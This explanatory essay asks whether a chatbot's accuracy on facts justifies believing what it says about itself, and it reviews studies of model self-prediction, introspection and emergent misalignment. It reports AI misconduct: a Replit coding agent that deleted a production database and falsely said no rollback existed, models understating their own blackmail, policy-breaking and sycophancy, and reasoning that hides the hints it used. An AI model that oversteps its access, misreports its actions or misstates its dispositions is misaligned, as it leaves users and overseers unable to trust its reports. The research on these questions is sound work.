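# Does trust in an AI system's factual answers carry over to what it says about itself?

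## What is an AI self-claim, and how does it differ from a factual answer?

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most questions people ask them are about the world, such as the boiling point of ethanol, the ruling in a court case, or the bug in a piece of code. A reply to one of these is a *factual answer*, a statement about something outside the model that anyone can check without consulting the model. Other questions are about the chatbot itself, such as which model it is, whether it saved the file, or whether it is honest. A reply to one of these is a *self-claim*, a model's statement about itself. Someone who has found a chatbot's factual answers reliable may come to believe its self-claims too. That would be *credibility spillover*, in which people believe a source more on one subject because it proved reliable on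 another.

Suppose a user has checked forty of a chatbot's answers against reference works and found nearly all of them correct. Such a record is now ordinary, since the strongest models correctly answer most questions that a layperson can check. The user then asks, "Would you ever mislead me?", and the chatbot replies that it would not. The forty checks taught the user something about the chatbot's factual answers, but it is much less clear what they showed about this reply, which the user cannot look up in a reference work.

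### Six kinds of self-claim

Self-claims vary a good deal in how one would go about checking them.

| Kind | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | "I am GPT-4." | The developer's documentation |
| Abilities and access | "I can't open web links." | Documentation, or simply trying it |
| Past actions | "I ran the tests and they passed." | Logs |
| Values and dispositions | "I wouldn't flatter you." | Behavioral measurement |
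| Safety | "I am safe." | Behavioral measurement, and only in part |
| Experience | "I enjoy these conversations." | No agreed test |

Claims about identity, abilities and past actions are mundane, and they are hard to check mostly because the user rarely has the documentation or logs. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database. When its user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could roll back the deletion, the assistant answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

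Logs record that an assistant ran a command, but not why. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) lists the settings in which people have little evidence except an AI's testimony about itself: the output is too long or complicated for a human to follow, the behavior is too rare to observe reliably, or the claim concerns purely internal reasoning.

The natural way to check a model's claims about its values and dispositions is *behavioral measurement*, observing how often it does something in tests instead of asking it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured sycophancy by asking a model exam questions, pushing back when it answered correctly, and recording how often it abandoned the right answer in each school subject. The measured rate poorly matched the model's own estimate of how often it would give in.

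Documentation is a weak substitute here. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target and says that production models do not yet fully match it. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their makers' published rules, cites as an example an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the specification. OpenAI now measures the gap too, using a test suite described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

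"I am safe" is a much broader claim than others about dispositions, because it summarizes the model's conduct in every situation it may meet, including those that nobody has yet observed. If evaluators run 3,000 independent trials and see no failure, a standard statistical bound puts the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still fail in up to a thousand of them. The bound also applies only to situations drawn from the same pool as the tests, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter. A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, as OpenAI acknowledges, and then behave differently in new situations.

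Tests can refute "I am safe" but cannot establish it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* about red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. A successful attack shows that a claim about the system is false, but a failed attack doesn't show that the claim is true. The same limit applies to the user's question because it includes the word "ever."

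Claims about experience are harder to check, because researchers do not agree on what would count as a test. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) surveys frameworks that range from checking a system for indicators of awareness to reasoning about its moral status under uncertainty. None of them treats the model's own claims as conclusive.

### How a model comes to make a claim about itself

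A model answers "Would you ever mislead me?" by the same process it uses to answer a question about ethanol. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given all the text so far, then the software picks one and the cycle repeats. The source of those probabilities matters when the subject is the model itself.

A model's claims about itself come partly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Some of that text is about AI, including news, product pages, safety research and novels about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) screened a training corpus for discussion of AI and for menacing non-human intelligences, and their filter flagged 9.3 percent of it. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. Each test question described a scenario and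 offered an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, at about 1 percent of the training data, reduced this to 9 percent, while documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent. The reduction extended to questions on topics the added documents had not covered, but the increase did not. The benefit of the positive documents also survived later training. The experiment measured chosen actions, not self-descriptions, but choosing what one would do in an imagined scenario is close to describing oneself, so text about AI probably shapes both.

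Pretraining text also contains many people's reports of their own thoughts. These reports give models what Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents," whether or not the models are introspective.

Developers next train the model to reply as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that this training selects and refines one character, the "Assistant", from the many that the model learned to simulate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also published a shorter version of this account. If the account is right, a user who reads "I would never mislead you" is reading what that character would say. The account is a hypothesis, but nobody disputes that developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways. In Lindsey's example, a model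 may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, not because it examined its own architecture.

Researchers can sometimes trace what an AI says about itself to its training data. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, often answered questions about its experiences with remarks such as "I genuinely don't know what I am." Anthropic's researchers investigated using influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. According to the company's report on the model, quoted in *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, they often found data written to shape the model's character, specifically data about uncertainty over consciousness. The hedging may be reasonable as philosophy, but it is poor evidence that the model examined itself and found the matter unclear.

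A system prompt is a block of instructions that the company running a product places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example in which a developer tells the assistant that it is Fred, a bot based on GPT-4, and that users must not learn about the GPT-4 part. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, the reply marked as compliant is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI adds that using outputs to mislead people may break its usage policies. The Model Spec also makes honesty a default that explicit instructions can override, so under those rules a flat "no" to "Would you ever mislead me?" would be false. A user might have to read the specification to learn this, because the assistant might not say so when asked.

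Finally, a model's self-claims can change with the conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Szeider in which models' self-reports shifted with the framing of the context while the task stayed the same. It also cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which personality scores shifted with question order and with what the model had seen earlier in the conversation.

The model doesn't need to inspect itself to answer this way. It might still do so, and Lindsey reports some genuine but unreliable introspection in Claude models. Introspection differs from recitation by meeting a condition Lindsey calls grounding, which means that the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* likewise requires self-claims to be causal as well as accurate. A user can't tell from the reply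 alone whether it meets this condition.

Self-claims also differ from factual answers in how a model learns them. People who wrote about ethanol had mostly measured it or copied from others who had, so a model that learns the text well also learns the facts. Pretraining text about AI cannot describe the finished model, because the model did not exist when people wrote it. The model can learn from that text how people picture AI systems in general, and the developer adds whatever it chooses. No process comparable to the one that makes the model's factual answers good does the same for its claims about itself.

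### Trust in whom, and about what

"The user trusts the chatbot" is an incomplete description because it leaves out what the user trusts the chatbot to do. Gabriel and colleagues describe reliance as a relation with three parts, in which A relies on B with regard to X. Some philosophers would speak only of "reliance" here, because they think only a being with motives and commitments can deserve trust or betray it. Gabriel and colleagues use "trust" more broadly, partly because users often experience the relationship as one of trust. The broader usage is harmless here as long as X is specified.

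*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the account of trust that organizational researchers cite most, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. The truster must also perceive the other party as acting with volition. A chatbot can meet this condition without having a will, as long as its user perceives it as having one.

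Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of earlier proposals about what makes a party seem worthy of trust to three factors. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives the party influence in a specific domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the truster, apart from its own profit. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A firm may trust a technically gifted employee with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer, which is why Mayer and colleagues call trust "domain specific." A party can also have some of these factors without the others. A mentor may be expert and scrupulous yet have no particular attachment to the junior colleague who is deciding whether to confess a mistake.

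Software can also be competent without serving its user's interests. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish *competence trust*, that an assistant has the skills for its job, from *alignment trust*, that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments toward the user. They imagine an assistant that books holidays and is designed to favor airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Every departure time it gives could be correct, so a user who checked forty of them would have excellent evidence of its ability but no sign that it favored companies that had paid.

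The forty answers in the original case are likewise evidence of ability in the subjects the user happened to check. The question "Would you ever mislead me?" is about integrity and perhaps benevolence. Benevolence is awkward to apply to a machine. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) adapts methods for vetting human staff to AI systems and finds that integrity, competence and consistency carry over reasonably well, but that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut.

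The factual record still has some bearing on integrity. According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge a party's integrity partly by whether its past actions are consistent and whether its words match its deeds. A chatbot that constantly misled its users could hardly have given forty mostly correct answers. How strongly those answers support its integrity depends on whether the questions offered any occasion to mislead, and questions about the boiling point of ethanol seldom do.

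### Three steps from good answers to a believed self-claim

The user's forty checks can lead to the belief that the chatbot would never mislead only if trust extends beyond the kind of answers checked. The user first finds factual answers correct and comes to rely on further answers of the same sort. That trust may then spread to other tasks, such as reviewing a contract or planning a course of treatment, and it may also extend to the chatbot's self-claims.

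An experimenter can test these steps separately. To test trust earned on facts, the experimenter would vary the accuracy of the answers people see and record how readily they accept the next one. To test the spread to other tasks, the experimenter would vary accuracy in the same way but measure reliance on a different kind of task. To test self-claims, the experimenter would compare how far people believe statements such as "I would not mislead you" after seeing a good record or a poor one. A positive result at one step does not guarantee a positive result at the next. Someone might rely on a chatbot only for dates, or might believe its account of its own honesty but refuse to use it for a contract. Believing a self-claim also does not always make people rely on the chatbot more. "I can make mistakes" is a self-claim too, and a user who believes it because of the chatbot's good record will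 check its answers more.

Martin and Mercer conjecture, without experimental evidence, that people may over-trust a model that is right most of the time more than one that is obviously unreliable, and that a mostly accurate history could let one very damaging lie go unnoticed. That lie could be a false figure among forty true ones, in which case trust only has to carry over from some factual answers to another, the most plausible kind of carryover. For the same history to make people believe a false self-claim such as "I would never mislead you", their trust in the model's factual answers would have to extend to what it says about itself, and few experiments have tested whether it does.

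## How accurate are models about themselves?

In the most thorough test so far of models' claims about their own conduct, published in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behavior poorly. They measured how often models did things such as lying under pressure, asked the same models to predict those rates, and compared the two. What accuracy the predictions had came mostly from information about how AI assistants in general behave.

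### Predicting one's own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, each of which measures a rate in several situations, or *conditions*. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer under pushback. Other evaluations measured exam accuracy, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, and *reward hacking*, which here means choosing the exam option that earns the most points even though the model thinks it is wrong. One measured how often a model under pressure contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally, and another measured how often it used a forbidden tool as pressure increased. Two came from a simulated airline help desk, where the model could break company policy or pass the customer to a human. The last put the model in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak documents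 or let a person die.

The pool had twelve entries from six labs. Six were small or midsize models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with written reasoning before the answer and once without.

The main score was the correlation, *r*, between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is +1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measurements and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The overall level doesn't affect it, so a model that predicted 10, 20 and 30 percent where the true rates were 40, 50 and 60 would score +1. The averages over all models and evaluations were as follows.

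| Basis of the prediction | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same, given its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general," given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
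| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

The first row is closest to a user asking "Would you ever mislead me?", and its correlation is barely distinguishable from zero. Even a correlation of +0.24 accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation in a set of rates.

The last three rows are controls, and without them the +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. If all models cave more readily on law than on arithmetic, a model that had learned this from its training text could predict its own caving fairly well without knowing anything specific about itself. To separate self-knowledge from such general knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed only the subject of the question. Asking about AI agents in general (+0.28) worked as well as asking about the model itself (+0.24), since the difference is within the noise.

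The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' answers, which may explain part of its lead, since an average is usually less noisy than a single answer. A further check avoids this problem by comparing each model's answers with every model's behavior. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of the others. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly larger.

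One example is the sycophancy test of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The study used 20 questions in each subject to measure how often Llama caved. When asked about one subject, Llama predicted that both it and a capable AI assistant would cave 0 percent of the time. It predicted 0 percent for itself in every other subject too, so its predictions had no spread. A correlation divides by that spread, so it was undefined, and the study counts such cases as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions varied and correlated with its behavior at +0.20 across the 23 subjects held back for the final test. The other models' average caving rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with its behavior more strongly, at +0.37.

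There is no sign that models know themselves better where they differ more from one another. If they all behaved alike, the weak results might be unsurprising, since there would be little to know about any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is particular to a model as 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)², where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. This share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, but as high as 0.97 for the airline evaluations. Yet in the airline evaluations, self-report correlated with policy violations at only +0.01, or +0.11 when models could see the exact items. Those two correlations are uncertain because each model had only seven test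 conditions.

Models might also know how they behave and withhold it. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reports only how many items on a list it would do, and comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item reveals the answer without the model having to admit to that item. In the six smaller models and four evaluations where they tried this, the answers had a correlation of +0.00 with behavior. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, though, asking models about themselves did suppress something, which seems to have been general knowledge about AI. Models consistently denied the behavior when asked about themselves, but when asked about AI agents in general, they gave graded answers that correlated with behavior at +0.26. The researchers concede that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

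After accounting for what the other models' behavior already predicted, a model's predictions about itself from the exact items still added a little (a partial correlation of +0.12), mostly from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. Direct self-report added nothing detectable. Testing a model on loosely similar situations also worked poorly. When the researchers generated new scenarios from the same descriptions, behavior in them correlated with the original rates at only +0.14, though the correlation was +0.56 for the blackmail evaluation. Measuring behavior is more accurate than asking the model when the tests closely resemble the situation in question, but in these experiments a general resemblance was often not enough.

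### The errors lean in the model's favor

Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so Blandfort and Pawar recorded that separately. The rates predicted in direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on the forbidden-tool evaluation.

Some of this is optimism about AI assistants in general. To isolate the part specific to asking models about themselves, the researchers compared models' predictions for "you" with their predictions for AI agents in general on the six evaluations of harmful conduct. The predictions for "you" were 15 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, asking about the model itself raised the prediction, so models don't simply predict lower rates for themselves on everything. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes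 it weaker evidence than the claims they registered in advance. They had predicted the general understatement beforehand, and the results confirmed it.

Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than smaller models'. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare the two, the three frontier models did better by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a small improvement. Where frontier models did predict better, they predicted the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, which suggests that they had learned more about AI assistants in general.

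Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4 nano took no harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions, with 20 samples per condition. If one of them had said "I would never do that," the tests would have supported the claim, unless the model had recognized them as tests and behaved accordingly. The study had to leave these models out of its blackmail results, however, because a correlation can't be computed when a model's rates don't vary. The remaining models did take harmful actions in some conditions, yet self-predictions on this evaluation stayed close to 0 percent even when the full scenario was shown. A user who hears "I would never do that" therefore can't tell from the words alone whether the denial is true. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not count as reassurance.

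### Names, versions and abilities

Models can fail to identify themselves fully, even though their identity is a plain fact. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a December 5 post with quick experimental results, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. He gave them no system prompt and let them spread probabilities over several guesses. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude) or version.

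Users of an ordinary chat product will rarely notice that a model can misidentify itself, because the system prompt usually gives the model's name. When a chatbot correctly states its version, it is mostly repeating what the operator wrote, so the claim is as reliable as the operator. Someone using the same model through another company's product may get an equally fluent wrong answer.

Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its small, cheap models, gave themselves similar scores. He then let models freely use the web and run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended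 and inferring that they must have been released later, which anyone who knew that date could also infer.

He suggests that models' pictures of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from anything they have done. Models seem to keep no usable memory of the millions of hard tasks they solved in training. This fits the generic answers that Blandfort and Pawar found, and it would explain why models overstate their good conduct but understate their abilities. Text about AI assistants describes them as well-behaved and, because it is always somewhat out of date, as less capable than the newest ones.

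Models can also overestimate their ability. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* inferred models' confidence from their choices in a game and found that they tended to behave overconfidently on reasoning questions, especially when they had to write a short answer instead of picking from a list. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, concluded that a lack of awareness of their own capabilities hinders AI agents. These findings don't contradict Variengien's, because a model can rate its general ability low and still be too confident in a particular answer. Users therefore have no simple way to correct for errors about ability, whereas for claims about conduct the direction of the error is at least known.

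Models have some sense of which questions they can answer. When shown the exact exam questions, the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study scored +0.43 at predicting their own accuracy by subject, their best result on any evaluation. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's accuracy better, at +0.62, as one would expect if the skill is judging how hard a question is.

Recognizing one's own writing is a narrower test of identity, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from other models' text, and they rarely did better than chance. Some earlier studies had reported above-chance results. If a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks "Did you write this?", the answer is weak evidence.

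### Stated values and actual choices

Other studies compare a model's *stated* dispositions, the values or traits it endorses when asked, with its *revealed* ones, the choices it makes in concrete situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 models and four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded items from psychological questionnaires as statements beginning "I recommend that a person should..." and had each model rate its agreement. They then wrote scenarios that pitted each statement against its opposite and recorded which action the model advised.

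In one scenario on impulsiveness, a user has five minutes left to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and has checked neither their work schedule nor their savings. Grok 4 advised booking at once, while all the human annotators preferred to wait. For the comparison with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues kept only the scenarios that divided people. They excluded cases like this one, in which people largely agreed, because a model might recommend caution in general and reasonably make an exception when one option is plainly better.

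Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. This is slightly weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it seems, because the middle of a seven-point scale may not correspond to half of a particular set of scenarios. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out the hedging a cautious adviser might prefer. Comparing the models with each other avoids the problem of matching the two scales. The models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice, so a user could not have used the self-ratings to choose the more cautious adviser.

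The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how one asks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time in the abstract. They then ranked the same values by the choices each model made in 3,000 dilemmas, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. They varied whether a model had to choose or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends."

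When models had to choose both when ranking values in the abstract and when resolving dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. When they could decline in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas, it rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. When they could decline in both, it fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined so often that few choices remained to rank. Letting models decline in the abstract raises the correlation by discarding weak preferences. If a model has no firm view on whether privacy outranks creativity, forcing it to choose adds a random answer to its stated ranking and makes that ranking less accurate.

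So the priorities a model volunteers and holds firmly can help predict its forced choices, and in this setup the correlation tended to be higher in more capable models. This supports self-claims more than any of Blandfort and Pawar's own results do, though they cite several studies in which stated preferences predicted behavior in particular settings. They object that these studies lack the generic control. If most models put truthfulness near the top of both lists, each model's stated list will match its choices fairly well, but so will another model's list. A correlation of 0.7 may therefore reflect shared values without showing that the model knows its own values.

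Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

### Models that report being harmful

The best evidence that a model's claims about itself can reflect real differences in its behavior comes from models that researchers have deliberately made harmful. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a small, specialized set of examples. When those examples are bad in one narrow way, such as insecure computer code, the model can become broadly harmful, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models' descriptions of themselves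 reflect this change.

Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1, some on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, keeping the worst of ten responses to each. They also had the models rate themselves on pairs such as "harmless or harmful" and "honest or dishonest." The models did this directly, by choosing a trait or giving a numerical rating, and indirectly, by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits.

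On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average, the spoiled models at 0.53, and the repaired models at 0.19. Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. None of the models saw examples of its own bad behavior before answering.

This finding counts against the +0.04, although the two studies measured different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that behaved very differently from one another, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a single model could predict in which situations it would misbehave. A model's self-reports might reflect that it has become generally harmful and still not predict when it will give way to pushback.

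Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that models trained to answer trivia questions wrongly keep answering wrongly when asked about themselves. For a model built to be honest, the wrong answer to "Are you honest or dishonest?" is "dishonest," which happens to be true after such training. This explanation fits the insecure-code models less well, because they also rated themselves as more harmful, though by less (0.36, against 0.62 for the trivia models), without being trained to answer questions wrongly. Another possibility is that a harmful character might claim to be harmful simply because it tends to say harmful things. Asking both sets of models to rate AI assistants in general would help distinguish these explanations.

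A developer who used self-ratings to check the repaired models would have overestimated how well the repair worked, which is the most serious kind of error here. The second round of training cut the trivia models' measured harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43, about two fifths, but their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, more than three quarters. The gap was in the two smaller sizes, which stayed fairly harmful while describing themselves as nearly harmless. The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after the repair than before it. A model that rates itself as harmful should be investigated, but these results make a harmless self-rating much weaker grounds for reassurance.

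### Can a model observe its own states?

These studies all compare a model's words with its behavior, while research on introspection tests whether a model can report what is going on inside it. In an early and influential study, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on the same behavior could. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) points out that the models did no better than a baseline before fine-tuning. It is also debatable whether a fine-tuned model that predicts the original model's responses is predicting "itself."

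Lindsey used a more direct method called *concept injection*. A model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called *activations*. He recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparable ordinary text, and treated the difference as the model's internal pattern for "all caps." He then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model immediately reported one and named it correctly, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20 percent of the time when he chose the place and strength of the injection well.

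In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread," into the model's previous reply. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its claim about a past action depended on an internal record, as a real report should, but tampering with that record produced a false claim that looked just like a true one.

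Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named the right concept. Other details in the model's reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense," may be embellishment.

Later work disputes what the detections show. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that when every trial contains either an injection or nothing unusual, a model that could sense only that something was odd would score as well as one that could tell its activations had been altered. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders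 cannot alter those models' activations.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so success at this task doesn't require access to those activations.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a more favorable result. An open model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection. The signal faded in the last layers, before it could affect the answer. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts had been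 injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification. A general sense that something was odd can't explain this, since it would be the same for every concept. If these findings hold for other models, they may have more information about their own states than they report.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy." He judged that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He left open whether models can introspect, because only the leading companies can examine the models most likely to have that ability.

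Even firm evidence that a model can detect concepts injected into its network would not be enough to support the claim "I would never mislead you." An injected concept is present in the network when the model answers, but how often the model misleads people depends on its behavior across thousands of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate, which exists only in how the weights respond across many situations. If so, a model with perfect access to its current activations might still have to estimate its own honesty from general knowledge.

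Models' explanations of their own answers can be incomplete. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put hints about the correct answer in prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A user who asks "Why did you choose that?" may therefore get a sensible argument that leaves out the actual cause.

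What a model says about its own experience can depend on formatting. Chat software wraps each message in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied eight small open models with and without the template. With it, they produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and less talk of feeling than without it. In three of the models, he also found a direction in the activations that could be adjusted to produce more or fewer disclaimers. Since the same model can claim or deny feelings depending on the template, neither answer is good evidence about whether it has any.

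The table shows how much support there is for each kind of claim a model makes about itself without outside help such as logs or documentation.

| Self-claim | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Model family ("I'm Claude") | Correct without a system prompt in Variengien's test | Good, unless the operator has instructed otherwise |
| Exact version or tier | Unknown to the models without a system prompt | Depends on the operator |
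| General ability | Recent models guess too low; some are overconfident on reasoning questions | Weak, with errors in both directions |
| Success on questions in view | +0.43 by subject in Blandfort and Pawar's study | Moderate, though mostly a judgment of difficulty |
| Authorship of a text | Rarely above chance for Bai and colleagues; earlier results conflict | Weak |
| Reasons for an answer | Models mention planted hints only in a minority of cases | Weak |
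| Current internal state | About 20 percent detection in Lindsey's best case; Singh and colleagues dispute its meaning | Contested |
| Values ("I put honesty first") | From below zero to about 0.7, depending on the answers Mahajan and colleagues allowed | Mixed, and perhaps not specific to the model |
| Good conduct ("I wouldn't flatter you") | +0.04, with harmful behavior understated | Very weak |
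| "I am harmful" | Self-ratings rose in the models Vaugrante and colleagues had spoiled | Some, after large changes |
| "I am safe" | Some models rated themselves nearly harmless while still harmful | None as reassurance |
| Experience ("I enjoy this") | Shifts with the chat template in Maczan's models | None, and no agreed test |

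## Does a good record on facts justify believing a source about itself?

Most people who ask a chatbot whether it would ever mislead them have never read a study of models' self-knowledge. Their evidence is their own experience with the chatbot, such as forty checked answers about chemistry and case law that were nearly all correct. Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before believing *testimony*, which is any statement offered as true that someone may believe on the speaker's word. On nearly all of their accounts, such a record does little to justify believing "I would never mislead you." The accounts differ over why, and on one of them an uninformed user might be entitled to believe the claim without any record.

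### What a listener needs

The debate is over what makes it reasonable to believe what others say. Nobody in it thinks that people can do without testimony. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes David Hume, whom reductionists count as an early ally, calling reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life."

*Reductionists* think that a speaker's saying something is not enough to justify believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes their view that a listener needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and must have no good reason to think the statement false. Believing a speaker then consists of hearing the statement, remembering whether similar statements turned out to be true, and drawing an inference.

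*Global* reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker objected that this category is too mixed. Your friends are probably very good at telling you what music they like and may be much worse on politics, so their average reliability across both is a poor guide to either. *Local* reductionists, including Fricker, ask instead for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion and about this kind of thing.

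Credibility spillover is the global reductionist's mistake applied to a single speaker. Someone who reasons "this chatbot usually gives true answers, so it is telling the truth about itself" is generalizing across two kinds of claim after checking only one. A local reductionist would ask whether the chatbot's past claims about itself turned out to be true. Most users could cite only a few minor cases, such as a time it said it couldn't open a link and was right.

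Critics usually complain that local reductionists demand too much. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows nothing about him. Local reductionists can reply that she knows something about the situation, for instance that strangers seldom gain by lying about directions. A chatbot's user might argue similarly that a large company stands behind the product and would be embarrassed if the chatbot lied. That is a reason for trust, but it is better evidence that the company tried to make the model honest than that it succeeded. Unlike the stranger, the company also gains from giving a reassuring answer.

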